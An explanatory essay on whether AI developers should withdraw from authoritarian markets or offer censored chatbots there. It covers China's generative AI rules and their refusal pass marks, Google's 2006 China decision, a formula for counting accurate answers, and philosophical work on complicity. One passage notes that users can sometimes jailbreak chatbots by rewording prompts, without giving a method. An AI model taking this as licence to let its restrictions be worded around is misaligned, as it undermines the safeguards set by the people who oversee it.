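# Withdrawing from authoritarian markets or offering censored AI services there

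## What the choice is, and what censorship rules require of a chatbot

A company that builds a general-purpose chatbot has to decide which countries to offer it in. Some governments, most prominently China's, restrict political speech and hold the company responsible for what its chatbot writes. A developer facing such rules can withdraw, which here means refusing, ending or blocking service to a country or to organisations controlled from it. It can instead offer a censored service, which is a product altered to refuse, omit or slant content because a state's law or officials require it.

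Defenders of the censored service argue that users learn more with it than they otherwise would, and that without the firm they would be left with something worse (the engagement argument). Critics answer that the firm becomes complicit, meaning that it shares responsibility for knowingly contributing to a wrong committed mainly by someone else. They also object to legitimation, meaning that a respected company's participation makes a regime or its censorship appear acceptable.

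A student in Chengdu might ask a chatbot what happened in Beijing in June 1989, when the army shot its way into the city centre to end weeks of protest around Tiananmen Square and killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands. If foreign developers have withdrawn, she will probably ask a Chinese chatbot, which has to follow the state's rules. If a foreign developer offers a censored service, she will get an answer those rules permit, which could be a refusal, a change of subject, or an account that leaves out the shooting. The same service would still help her with chemistry homework or a cover letter. In either case, she might also reach an uncensored service abroad through a virtual private network, software that routes her traffic through another country. The Chinese state has not approved that service, and its developer may not allow her to use it. She can get a full answer there if she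 knows how to connect, is willing to take the risk, and isn't blocked.

### China's rules for public chatbots

The basic rules are in the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in force since 15 August 2023. They cover anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Providing a service includes offering a model through an API, a programming interface that lets other companies build the model into their products. The rules do not apply to a university or firm that develops or uses a model without offering it to the public.

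Article 4 requires providers to "uphold the Core Socialist Values". It bans content that incites subversion, endangers national security, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity and social stability. It also bans obscenity, "fake and harmful information", and content that promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred. Article 9 holds providers responsible as producers of online content, so a company is responsible for its chatbot's words much as if it had written them.

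A provider that discovers illegal content must also stop generating it, correct the model through further training and report the content to the authorities. If it discovers a user engaged in illegal activity, it must warn, restrict or cut off the user, keep the records and report that too. The measures forbid providers from unlawfully handing over users' inputs, but a report required by law is presumably lawful. For a foreign company, the reporting duty may be more serious than the censorship, since a political question can become evidence against the person who typed it.

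A service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must also undergo a security assessment and file with the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. If an application calls a model that has already been filed, it registers with a local office instead. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 national filings and 435 local registrations from April 2024 to the end of 2025.

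Two technical documents set out what the assessment covers. China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued the first, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003), in 2024. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued its successor, *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), in 2025, and it took effect on 1 November that year. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it.

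Both documents list the same 31 types of risk. Eight are violations of socialist core values and closely follow Article 4. Nine concern discrimination, five commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, and seven the rights of individuals, including privacy and reputation. The last two cover inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. Most of the list would be familiar to a safety team in California, but the first group contains the political demands, which are broad. The list names no event, person or date, not even June 1989, so each company has to judge where officials would draw the line when it writes its own test questions and compiles its own keyword library. The library must contain at least 10,000 keywords, with at least 200 for each of the eight risks in the first group, and be updated every week.

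The company then tests its model on samples from those question banks. The main figures did not change between 2024 and 2025:

| What the test checks | Minimum size of the question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of answers | 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the risks |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 questions covering the 17 risks in the first two groups | 300 | At least 95% refused |
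| Questions the model must not refuse | 500 questions, including ones on China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs" | 300 | At most 5% refused |

With samples of 300 questions each, the model must refuse at least 285 of the forbidden questions and may refuse no more than 15 of the permitted ones. The bank of permitted questions must include at least 20 on China's system and another 20 on its history, so a company cannot pass by having its model refuse every question about Chinese politics. The answers must also avoid the eight political risks, which pushes developers towards writing acceptable accounts of Chinese history.

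The rules also cover training data. A company must reject any data source in which more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", and when people check a sample of at least 4,000 training items, 96 percent must be clean. TC260 also barred training on information that China blocks, a clause that the main chapters of the 2025 standard do not repeat. A model trained on the open web could have trouble meeting either version, even if its developer filters the output. Users who keep rephrasing a forbidden question could lose access to the service. The 2024 document called for measures such as suspension after three forbidden inputs in a row or five in a day, while the 2025 text lets the company set the number but requires it to announce its rule.

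How strictly regulators and companies apply these standards is uncertain. GB/T marks a recommended standard, and the 2025 text puts the 90 percent threshold in the main body but gives the two refusal rates in an appendix "for reference". CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the documents, traces the standards to the leadership's worry about output that the Communist Party finds objectionable, but questions how far companies will follow them in their rush to release models (CSET, 2025). The figures show what an applicant should prepare for, but they do not measure how any chatbot in use behaves.

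### Whether a foreign chatbot has got through

No foreign developer is known to have received approval for a general-purpose chatbot in China. The closest cases are assistants built into other products, and they rely on Chinese models. In November 2025, the Beijing Municipal Government announced the approval of a Mercedes-Benz in-car assistant in *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing*. The assistant handles voice commands, navigation and cabin controls, and it runs on Skylark, a model from ByteDance, the Chinese company that developed TikTok.

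Apple's case took longer. In November 2024 a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration told the Financial Times that foreign device makers would find approval "simple and straightforward" if they used Chinese models that were already cleared, but would face a "difficult and long process" if they used their own (reported in MacRumors, *Apple Intelligence Faces Complex Approval Process in China*, 2024). This was consistent with TC260-003, which then required anyone building on another company's foundation model to use one already filed.

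On 15 July 2026, the regulator cleared seven phone-based AI services, including Apple's and Samsung's, according to Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026). The following month, three unnamed people told Reuters that Apple had trained a separate model for China with Alibaba's help, according to *Apple trains its own AI model for China market with Alibaba’s support*, published in The Indian Express. Apple's model would work alongside Alibaba's own model, Qwen, but it was unclear how the two would divide the work. Reuters added that Apple would be the first foreign company with Beijing's approval to offer a proprietary model in China. If that is right, no foreign developer had won approval for its own chatbot before then. Apple opened a trial to developers on 4 November and announced public access for December, AFP reported in Hürriyet Daily News'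 *Apple AI tools come to China after two-year delay*. The first release has 18 features, including call translation and message summaries, but leaves out the latest version of Siri.

Nobody has shown that a company like OpenAI or Anthropic could offer even a censored chatbot in China. AFP judged that the major American developers were unlikely to get clearance. If one did, but had to run on a Chinese partner's model, the student in Chengdu would get much the same answer about 1989 under a foreign brand. The engagement argument has little force in that case, because it assumes that the foreign firm brings something of its own.

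Elsewhere, a developer may face the choice after it has entered the market. ChatGPT is already available in the United Arab Emirates, and Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, reported that OpenAI planned to adjust it where Emirati law prohibits certain content. This was separate from a planned version for the government's own use. A developer in that position decides topic by topic what to restrict, rather than deciding once whether to enter. To withdraw, it would have to take away a service that people already use.

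### How censoring a chatbot differs from censoring search

A censored search engine returns a list with entries missing. The remaining entries still come from different authors, the user can try other words, and an outsider can compare the list with an uncensored one. A chatbot returns a single composed answer. It can refuse to answer, deflect by changing the subject or offering a generality, or give a fluent but slanted account, such as one that describes the end of the 1989 protests without mentioning any deaths. An attentive user can at least infer from a refusal that the topic is forbidden, but she can't tell that an answer is slanted unless she already knows the history.

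Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, draw a related contrast between chatbots and social media. Researchers can find and count the posts a platform has deleted, but only the person who asked a chatbot sees its refusal. A chatbot's limits apply to requests, so they are applied again to each new phrasing. They also affect ordinary work that content moderation never touched, such as drafting, translating or organising an event. When the researchers tested ten models, they found that non-compliant responses shifted from refusal towards deflection in Chinese, the language most users in China would use.

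Censors have looser control over a chatbot than over a search engine in one respect. As Albergotti points out, a language model's output is somewhat unpredictable, and users can sometimes word prompts to get around its restrictions, which is called jailbreaking. A chatbot may therefore reveal in one conversation what it withheld in another, whereas an entry deleted from a search engine stays deleted. A restriction's reach also depends on where the developer puts it. Liu and colleagues distinguish limits in the software around a model, which apply only to the provider's own service, from limits trained into the model's parameters, which remain in every copy of the model.

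A provider that removes content can at least tell users that it has done so. This is called disclosed omission, and removing content without telling them is silent omission. A search engine can disclose an omission with a line at the foot of the page. A chatbot can show a message in place of the answer, and OpenAI plans notices of this kind for the Emirates. In a hypothetical example from Albergotti, a user asks about gay rights in a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content and reads that the request violates local law. She learns nothing about gay rights from the notice, but she knows that there is information to look for elsewhere.

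A developer can disclose a refusal more easily than a slanted answer, because disclosing a slant would require marking, sentence by sentence, what the account leaves out. The Chinese standards require providers to publish a service's limitations and a summary of the models behind it. Their transparency clauses do not require providers to tell users when an answer is incomplete for political reasons. The clauses do not forbid such a notice either, though the regulator might not tolerate one.

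### Who is doing the restricting

A foreign chatbot may be unavailable in a country for three reasons, and people debating withdrawal often confuse them. The developer may decline to serve the country. The censoring state may block the service or withhold a licence. For example, Article 20 of the Chinese central government's measures provides for "technical measures" against foreign services that break the rules. Finally, the developer's home state may forbid the business through sanctions or export controls.

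Developers, Beijing and Washington have all restricted AI in China, but not all by blocking chatbots. China had long blocked the ChatGPT app when OpenAI cut off Chinese developers' access to its API in 2024, and some developers had been using the API to get around the block, according to GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China*. GZERO reports that neither government forced OpenAI's decision. Washington was also using export controls to keep advanced chips from Chinese AI companies. The controls GZERO describes apply to hardware, so they hold back China's AI industry but do not themselves bar people in China from using American chatbots.

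How much credit or blame a developer deserves for staying out of China depends on which restriction kept its service out. If China would have blocked the service anyway, most users lose little when the developer withdraws, and the developer gives up little by doing so. If China would have licensed a censored version, the developer gave something up by refusing, and users may have too. If the developer's own government forbids it to enter China, the developer has not made a choice.

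### The facts in dispute

The case for offering a censored service depends on the service telling users more than the products they would otherwise use, including on subjects the state cares about. Better help with homework would be a benefit, but not the one defenders claim. Their case also depends on the replacement claim, that if this firm does not supply the service, another will supply one at least as bad. And it assumes that people want the extra information enough to read it and can recognise it when they see it.

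The critics' arguments also depend on facts. The charge of legitimation holds only if a foreign firm's presence changes how users or other governments regard the censorship. Some critics also fear spillover, in which one country's speech restrictions affect answers given to users elsewhere, and audits can look for that. The claim that withdrawal does users little harm assumes that many of them can find uncensored information another way or would lose little without the service. The charge of complicity depends less on such findings, since someone can think it wrong to help a censor even if the users gain. But anyone weighing that wrong against the good a censored chatbot might do has to know how much good that is.

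## The argument that a censored service is better than none

Defenders of censored services often put their case in a slogan: some information is better than none. Spelled out, the engagement argument has four premises:

1. The censored service gives users some accurate information on subjects the state restricts.
2. Without it, those users would have less.
3. The firm's absence would change nothing for the censor, because other companies supply, or soon would supply, something at least as bad.
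4. The firm's presence may, over time, widen what the state allows.

All four claims are factual, but some are much easier to check than others. An auditor can test the first by putting sensitive questions to the service. To test the second, a researcher also has to know what the same people would otherwise use, and a firm still deciding whether to enter can only guess at that. The third and fourth are predictions about competitors and officials. Defenders could drop the fourth and keep their conclusion, but they need the second, because the service does nothing to inform users who would learn as much without it.

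Even if all four are true, concluding that the firm should offer the service also requires the moral premise that a firm should do whatever leaves people best informed, even when it has to do some of the censoring. Critics who object to complicity itself will reject that premise.

### Google's defence of its Chinese search engine

Google made the best-known version of the argument in January 2006, when it launched Google.cn, a search engine that removed results to comply with Chinese law. Until then it had served China from abroad through Google.com, which it did not censor. In *Google in China* (2006), Andrew McLaughlin, the company's senior policy counsel, conceded that filtering "clearly compromises our mission" but argued that offering no search at all to a fifth of the world's population compromised it "far more severely".

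Elliot Schrage, a Google vice president, gave Congress the details the next month in *Testimony of Google Inc* (2006). People in China could not reach Google.com about 10 percent of the time. Its pages took more than seven times as long to download as those of Baidu, the leading Chinese search engine, and users were moving to Baidu. Google blamed filtering at China's international gateways. Only servers inside the country could avoid that filtering, and a local presence required a licence and self-censorship. Google estimated that fewer than 2 percent of searches in China would lose any results. It promised to tell users when it removed results, to keep its email and blogging services out of China, and to leave Google.com open and unfiltered. Schrage also admitted that Google wanted to be in China for business reasons.

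The 2 percent figure covers all searches, and by Google's account most of those were for things like weather, games, travel and local news. It doesn't show what a person who searched for the 1989 protests would find. Google could have removed every accurate page on the subject and still affected very few searches.

People in China also had an alternative to Google.cn. They had been able to reach Google.com for several years, according to the OpenNet Initiative, a research project on internet filtering, although the state blocked some Google services and filtered searches for banned keywords. ABC News' *Google Defends Censorship of Web Sites* quotes McLaughlin calling the result "a heavily degraded user experience that amounts to no information". He was probably right about some searches, since Schrage testified that many politically sensitive queries never reached Google's servers. For other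 searches, a slow service that worked nine times in ten was much better than nothing. Whether Google.cn left people better informed therefore depended partly on how many of its users came from Baidu and how many came from Google.com.

### Counting accurate answers

The same comparison applies to a chatbot, and a simple formula makes it explicit. Suppose a censored service draws D users from domestic services and U users from uncensored ones. Each user asks one sensitive question, meaning a question whose accurate answer the state restricts. Let *a*, *d* and *u* be the shares of such questions that the censored, domestic and uncensored services answer accurately. The gain in accurate answers is then:

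D(*a* − *d*) − U(*u* − *a*)

The first term is what people gain by leaving domestic services, and the second is what people lose by leaving uncensored ones.

Here is an invented example. The censored service attracts 300 people from domestic chatbots, which answer 20 percent of sensitive questions accurately, and 30 people from uncensored chatbots, which answer 90 percent accurately. The result depends on how accurate the censored service is:

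| Accuracy of the censored service (*a*) | Answers gained by the 300 | Answers lost by the 30 | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 30 | 18 | Gain of 12 |
| About 0.264 | About 19 | About 19 | Break-even |
| 0.22 | 6 | 20.4 | Loss of 14.4 |

The censored service is better than the domestic ones in every row, but at 22 percent it leaves the 330 people worse informed as a group, because 30 of them gave up a service that was right nine times in ten.

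Setting the gain to zero gives the break-even point, *a* = (D*d* + U*u*) / (D + U), which is the average accuracy the service's users had before they switched. In the example, they would have received 87 accurate answers to 330 questions, an accuracy of about 0.264. A censored service therefore has to be more accurate than that average to produce a gain, which is harder than being more accurate than its domestic competitors.

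By the same formula, for each person who switches to the censored service from an uncensored one, (*u* − *a*)/(*a* − *d*) people have to switch from a domestic one to make up the loss. That is six people when the censored service is 30 percent accurate and 34 when it is 22 percent accurate. A small improvement on domestic chatbots can justify the censored service only if hardly anyone leaves an uncensored one for it.

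Some people would probably switch from uncensored services to a licensed one, because it would be legal, fast and usable without a virtual private network. Google didn't force anyone to switch, since it left Google.com open, but the speed it advertised for Google.cn gave people a reason to.

When the formula is used with real numbers, *u* should measure the answers that reach people in the country, so a blocked connection counts as a failure even if the service would have answered perfectly in California. Going by Google's account of its lost queries, *u* for Google.com in 2005 may have been quite low. *U* should include only people who stop taking their sensitive questions to an uncensored service. If the student in Chengdu uses a licensed chatbot for chemistry and still goes abroad to ask about 1989, she has lost nothing. The formula leaves out people who previously used no chatbot, and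 they can only add to the gain. At 30 percent accuracy, 30 such people would get nine accurate answers they would not otherwise have had.

### What the count leaves out

Most of what people ask a chatbot has nothing to do with politics. If Google's estimate was right, more than 98 percent of searches in China would have lost no results to its filtering, and all of them would have been faster. Such practical help is a respectable reason to offer a service, but it would be just as good a reason if the service answered no sensitive questions.

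The risk of surveillance is an argument against offering a censored service. Google kept its email and blogging services out of China because, as Schrage explained, data may fall under the jurisdiction of the country where a company stores it. Human Rights House, a network of human rights organisations, warned that users of such services leave traces that could later help someone find and punish them. It also reported that the Chinese authorities were content to see email, chat and blogs left out, since people could use them to organise unrest.

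A chatbot developer would find that precaution hard to copy, because its product is private conversation. Given the reporting duty in China's rules, someone who moves from an uncensored foreign service to a licensed one may lose safety as well as accuracy. Accurate answers about 1989 are hard to weigh against an arrest, and the formula provides no way to do it.

The formula also counts refusals and slanted answers alike, as zero accurate answers, even though a slanted answer leaves anyone who believes it worse informed and a refusal does not. In the invented case, the censored service is accurate 30 percent of the time. If it slants another 50 percent of its answers and refuses the rest, while the domestic services slant only 20 percent and refuse 60, the 300 people who switch from domestic services gain 30 accurate answers but also receive 90 more slanted ones. Whether they are better informed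 depends on how many of the slanted answers they believe, and they may well trust a famous foreign company more than a domestic one.

### Whether someone else would supply it anyway

The third premise, the replacement claim, is an old excuse in other lines of work. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined it in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but he points out, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't.

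Glover saw that the excuse "someone else will do it if I don't", if valid, would justify almost anything. Somebody will always take the job of hired killer, or of running the gas chamber at Belsen. Most people would reject the excuse in those cases, but Glover thought it very hard to refute for anyone who judges decisions by their consequences.

The usual reply is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. If every AI developer reasoned that the others would offer a censored chatbot anyway, all of them would offer one, each blaming the rest. Glover was not persuaded by this test because, as he argued drawing on the philosopher David Lyons, a fair description of an act has to include the circumstances that affect its results. The developer's act is then "offering a censored chatbot where another company would offer one anyway", and if every developer in that position did the same,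 the results would be no worse than if one did. Glover also rejected versions of the test that ignore how others will behave, since people who follow them can make matters worse. For example, a state that disarms alone because everyone ought to disarm may be destroyed.

So one firm's restraint may achieve nothing, even if restraint by all of them would achieve a lot. This is a serious but limited reply to the charge that every firm can use the same excuse. If five foreign developers each enter a market because they expect the other four to enter, their predictions come true only because all five act on them, and they could instead agree to stay out. In 2006, Schrage told Congress that Google was exploring common guidelines with other internet firms, though these were to cover matters such as disclosure and data protection rather than a joint refusal.

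Even a joint refusal would leave China's domestic chatbots running. Such a refusal could matter more in a country with no AI developers of its own, although a local company might build a censored service on an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

Glover's scientist is offered a job that somebody else will fill if he declines it. A foreign AI firm deciding whether to enter China is in a different position, because a country has no fixed number of chatbots. If the firm enters, it adds a censored service to those already there, and if it stays out, nobody has to take its place. Defenders of entry can still argue that users would end up with something as bad if the firm stayed out, but they can't argue that the amount of censorship work in the world would be the same either way.

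Glover thought side effects offered a more promising answer to the excuse. A scientist who refuses can look for more useful work and can campaign against chemical weapons without looking like a hypocrite. His refusal may also slightly change what his colleagues consider respectable. If he takes the job while secretly planning to work slowly, he has to keep up a deception that may spread to the rest of his life. The same considerations apply to a firm deciding whether to build a censored chatbot. Its engineers could work on something else, its criticism of censorship will sound weaker once it has a licence, and other developers may follow it into the market. Glover also described spirals, in which each person's choice makes the next person more likely to make the same choice, so a decision with almost no direct effect can end up having a large effect.

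None of this guarantees that refusing is better. Glover imagined a scientist with no influence, a large family and little chance of other work, for whom the side effects might favour taking the job. He thought someone of Bertrand Russell's standing would make far more difference. A well-known AI developer is closer to Russell, so it has less right than most to say that its choice won't matter.

Bernard Williams had already published a similar case in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart. An abridged version, *Against Utilitarianism*, describes George, an unemployed chemist in poor health with small children. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which George opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to a rival without such scruples who will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

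George's case is stronger than the usual excuse because he would probably slow the research down by accepting the job. A developer that wants to use the same argument has to show that it would censor less zealously than its competitors. China's uniform pass marks leave limited room for that. A reluctant developer could write narrower test questions and keyword lists than an eager one, but a regulator who noticed could object. In the formula, the room for censoring less is the gap between *a* and *d*.

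Williams argued that the utilitarian answer, that George should obviously take the job, ignores the special responsibility people have for what they do themselves, as opposed to what others do. He did not deny that George's refusal has consequences, only that it makes the rival do anything. In a companion case, a captain offers to spare the other prisoners if a visitor shoots one of them. Williams thought the captain would be lying if he responded to a refusal by saying "you leave me with no alternative". By the same reasoning, a government that turns to a worse chatbot after a foreign firm refuses has made that choice itself.

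This doesn't prove that George should refuse, or that the firm should. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) points out that Williams objected to the way utilitarians reach their answer, not necessarily to the answer. Glover objected more strongly. He admired people who live by what he called the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's declaration that lies may come into the world, and even rule it, but not through him. But he warned that others may suffer when someone refuses to take part in wrongdoing. The student in Chengdu would be one of them if a refusal really left her with nothing better than a more heavily censored chatbot.

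Williams also discussed the precedent effect, in which people take one person's act as permission for their own. He dismissed it in George's case because George is not a public figure, but a leading AI developer's entry into a censored market would be news. Williams noted that the effect rests on a confusion, since followers may copy the act in circumstances where it does more harm. For example, a firm that entered China with clear notices about omissions and strict limits on the data it kept might encourage another to enter without these safeguards.

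### Whether staying buys influence

The fourth premise is that a firm inside a country can gradually widen what the state permits. McLaughlin called continued engagement the best and perhaps the only way for Google to bring universal access to information to China. In February 2006 the Committee to Protect Journalists, a press freedom organisation, instead urged Western internet companies to use their superior technology and market dominance to resist demands for censorship (*CPJ urges Internet companies to put principles before profits in China*, 2006).

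A firm has leverage when the state wants something from it that is hard to get elsewhere, and when officials believe the firm would leave. Superior technology can help with the first condition. But the more a defender stresses that superiority, the weaker the claim that another company would replace the firm, because the state would lose something if no competitor could match the service. If a competitor could immediately offer an equally good one, threatening to leave would give the firm no leverage. The claims about leverage and replacement can both be true only in narrow cases, such as when a government values a firm's technology but could get anyone to do its censorship.

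Google did not dominate the Chinese search market in 2006. Schrage cited outside estimates that Baidu's share had grown from 2.5 percent in 2003 to 46 percent in 2005, while Google's had fallen below 30 percent. He was defending the decision to enter, so he had reason to stress Google's weakness, but if the estimates were right, officials could expect most users to manage without Google.

Google's clearest success in resisting the Chinese authorities came when it had no operations or employees in China. In the autumn of 2002, Chinese users lost all access to Google.com. Google declined to enter China and accept its rules, and access largely returned within about two weeks. Schrage presented this as a reward for standing firm, but he did not say why the authorities relented. The state could still punish Google without banning it. Schrage testified that the service soon became slow and unreliable,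 and that users were sometimes redirected to Chinese search engines.

Once a firm has revenue, staff and equipment in a country, it has more to lose by leaving. McLaughlin promised "significant and growing investments" in China, and each of those would have made a threat to leave less believable. Officials can exploit this by adding restrictions gradually. A firm that would have rejected ten new restrictions at once may accept them one by one if each does the firm less harm than leaving would. A government can also threaten local employees personally.

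Global Voices, an international network of writers and translators, attributes two of Apple's decisions to political pressure. According to journalists' sources, Apple handed encryption keys to the Chinese government despite its claims about security. The same year, it removed an app that the Russian opposition had built to coordinate votes. Global Voices does not show that Apple acted out of fear of losing revenue, so the examples are better evidence that operating in a country gives its government influence over a firm than of how the government uses that influence.

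If the Chinese regulator did accept Apple's own AI model, Apple may have won a concession on whose technology it could use. That would be different from persuading the regulator to allow less censorship of the model's answers about politics.

A foreign firm might also widen access indirectly, by forcing domestic companies to improve. Schrage argued that without Google, Chinese search engines would feel less pressure to build better tools. They might well compete on speed and ease of use, but a licensed company can't openly compete by offering more of what the law forbids. It could still interpret vague rules narrowly or tell users when it has removed something, and a foreign firm that did so without being punished might show others what the authorities would tolerate.

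A firm that wants leverage needs to decide in advance which demands it would refuse and convince officials that it would refuse them. Schrage told Congress that Google would "not hesitate to reconsider" if it could not achieve its aims in China. He did not name a demand that would make Google leave, so a Chinese official reading his testimony would have learned little about which demands to avoid.

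## The argument from complicity and legitimation

The charge of complicity concerns what a foreign firm does when it agrees to the state's rules. Critics can object that the firm hides the killings of 1989 from a student in Chengdu because officials don't want her to know about them, even if defenders are right that she gets more accurate answers because the firm is there. The charge of legitimation needs separate evidence, because it concerns how the firm's presence affects the reputation of the regime and its rules.

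### When a contribution makes a firm complicit

Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin argue in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) that contributing to someone else's wrongdoing is wrong in itself but may still be the right thing to do if nothing else would achieve some greater good. Hugo Slim's 2013 review of the book recounts the case that prompted it. A young soldier in a war-torn country asked Lepora whether he should use condoms when he committed rape. She said yes, then wondered whether her answer made her complicit in any rape he went on to commit.

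Their threshold for complicity is low. The chapter that sets it, which the blogger georgia15 excerpts in *Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin. On Complicity and Compromise (2013)*, gives three conditions:

1. The person contributes to the wrong, neither involuntarily nor by accident.
2. She knows that she is contributing, or is to blame for not knowing.
3. She knows that the other party is doing wrong, or is to blame for not knowing.

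For Lepora and Goodin, someone can be complicit without sharing the wrongdoer's aim or joining in. One of their examples is the United States lending Britain ships for its war with Germany, which contributes to the war without joining it. They contrast their view with that of the philosopher Christopher Kutz, who, as they read him, defines complicity by an intention to take part. The disagreement matters for AI developers, who presumably want a licence and don't care whether anyone forgets a massacre. If complicity required a shared purpose, most of them would not be complicit. On Lepora and Goodin's view, they have "a case to answer", meaning they must justify what they did, and may succeed.

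Involvement above the threshold varies in kind and weight. Slim describes three groups of acts: full joint wrongdoing, contributions of differing significance, and acts that contribute nothing overt but acknowledge or accept the wrong. The table in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* puts people who carry out a plan they share with the wrongdoer in the first group, and collaborators, who follow the wrongdoer's plan, in the second. A foreign developer that censors because its licence requires it is a collaborator in this sense. Alibaba and Baidu, which helped draft China's 2025 standard, are closer to joint wrongdoers.

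Slim names four factors that affect how grave a contribution to a wrong is: whether the wrong could have happened without it (essentiality), how large a part it played (centrality), how directly it led to the wrong (proximity), and whether anyone can undo it (irreversibility).

### Three developers

A developer that trains its own model to refuse questions about a massacre makes a central contribution to censorship, because the refusal is itself the censorship and nobody else's decision comes between the training and the user who gets no answer. Whether the contribution is essential depends on how one describes the wrong. The state could keep most people ignorant of the massacre without the developer, but only the developer could train this model to refuse. The developer can reverse the training while the model stays on its servers. If it publishes the model's parameters, copies that refuse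 will stay in circulation whatever it decides later.

A second developer hands the filtering to a local partner, which screens users' questions and the model's answers. The partner writes the keyword list and can quickly switch the filter off, so the developer's contribution to the censorship is less direct and easier to reverse. That contribution is still fairly important, because the developer supplies the model and chose the partner knowing what it would do. If the developer never asks what the partner blocks, its ignorance doesn't excuse it, because Lepora and Goodin treat culpable ignorance like knowledge. The partner may also keep records of who asked what, so delegating could reduce the developer's part in censorship but increase its part in surveillance, where the harm is hardest to undo.

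The third developer only sells a company in the country access to its model. If the customer is a bank whose programmers use the model to check code, the developer contributes to no censorship, and China's rules for public chatbots don't apply. If the customer runs a public chatbot with its own filter, the developer does contribute, though indirectly. The customer could probably buy another model, and the developer can end the contract. The developer still has to justify its part if it knows what the customer is building. In China, the rules on API access could also make it responsible for the chatbot's answers, much like the first developer.

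### Brenkert's defence of a guilty Google

The book chapter *Google in China: Corporate Responsibility on a Censored Internet* argues from natural law and universal human rights that a socially responsible company must not help implement a repressive state's censorship, whatever the justification. In *Google, Human Rights, and Moral Compromise*, George Brenkert (2009) agrees that Google did wrong in China but concludes that its actions there were permissible.

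Brenkert, a business ethicist, begins by arguing that the right to information forbids others to block what a person could otherwise obtain, but doesn't oblige any particular company to supply it. The Washington Post doesn't violate anyone's right when it declines to print a story. A search engine that listed only evangelical websites wouldn't either, as long as people could use another one. Google's filtering was different because the Chinese government required it of every search engine as part of an effort to keep certain pages from everyone.

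Brenkert calls this obedient complicity. A business is guilty of it when it follows a government's laws in ways that support the government's intentional and significant violation of human rights, even if doing the same thing on its own initiative would violate nobody's rights. He compares Google to a company that chose to operate in South Africa under apartheid and followed its rules.

The replacement claim doesn't answer this charge. Under a 2004 UN document, a company's assistance counted as complicity only if the abuse would probably not have happened to the same extent, or in the same way, without it. Brenkert thinks Google would not be complicit under that test, since the censorship would have been much the same without Google, and he rejects the test for that reason. He also rejects the business ethicist Michael Santoro's view that a company has such duties only if it can influence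 the government and withstand retaliation. He says that view would let a company do a wide range of harm and disclaim responsibility because it was too weak to change the policy.

Having found Google complicit, Brenkert asks whether it could justify the compromise. He thinks the question arises only when the facts are uncertain, the decision can't wait, important values conflict, and the firm is vulnerable to what others do. Google's position in 2006 met all four conditions, in his view. He then applies four criteria, which give different results for a chatbot:

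| Criterion | What Brenkert asks | His view of Google in 2006 | A foreign chatbot with a Chinese licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Does the firm disadvantage others that respect the right? Would respecting it demand too great a sacrifice? | All its competitors filtered, and staying out would have hurt it badly | Foreign rivals that had refused to censor would be at a disadvantage |
| Harm | How severe and lasting is the harm, and does the firm add to it? | Google added little or nothing, and threatened no lives directly | Slanted answers and reports on users could add harm |
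| Integrity | Did the firm recognise the wrong and protect its central values? | Yes, though its integrity suffered | Depends on how the firm decides |
| Mitigation | Does the firm reduce the violation where it can? | In part, with notices and no email or blogs | Notices can disclose refusals, but the product is private conversation |

Brenkert's finding on fairness depends on his assumption that staying out of China would have seriously harmed Google. He cites a report that Google co-founder Sergey Brin did not expect much profit there for years, so the danger was to the company's long-term position. An AI developer making the same argument today would have to show a comparable danger, which is difficult because the largest American developers have grown without a licensed chatbot in China.

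The harm criterion depends on the replacement claim. Brenkert compares Google's filter to one more screen in front of a view that other screens already block. The comparison suits a search engine that removes links, but a chatbot can also give a false account of the blocked information.

Brenkert holds that even a justified compromise leaves the firm guilty. He regards this as an advantage of his position, because human rights groups can still complain and the firm has to keep looking for a way to end the compromise. He lists further steps Google should consider, including publishing the terms it filters, naming whoever requires the filtering, and telling users how to get around it. A Chinese regulator would be unlikely to license a chatbot that taught people to evade censorship, so a firm may be unable to take some of the steps that would strengthen its case.

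### The clean-hands objection

Brenkert thinks that critics who want Google to leave are asking for moral purity, which may be out of reach for most people and businesses. A sharper version of this objection is that refusal is self-regarding, because the firm keeps its own hands clean while a student in Chengdu, who never asked it to leave, is left with a domestic chatbot. Philosophers discuss related cases as the problem of dirty hands. According to the review *Complicity and Moral Accountability*, Lepora and Goodin see puzzles about complicity in that problem and in the Solzhenitsyn principle that Glover discussed.

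One answer is that the firm refuses because of what it would be doing to the student, just as a doctor may refuse to lie to a patient for the patient's sake rather than to protect the doctor's own record. This answer is weaker if the student knows what the service leaves out and would rather have it than nothing. She could reasonably make that choice if the service discloses its omissions, but not if it slants its answers.

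Her consent wouldn't settle the matter either, because relatives of people killed in 1989 also have an interest in whether a famous chatbot acknowledges the deaths, and they haven't consented.

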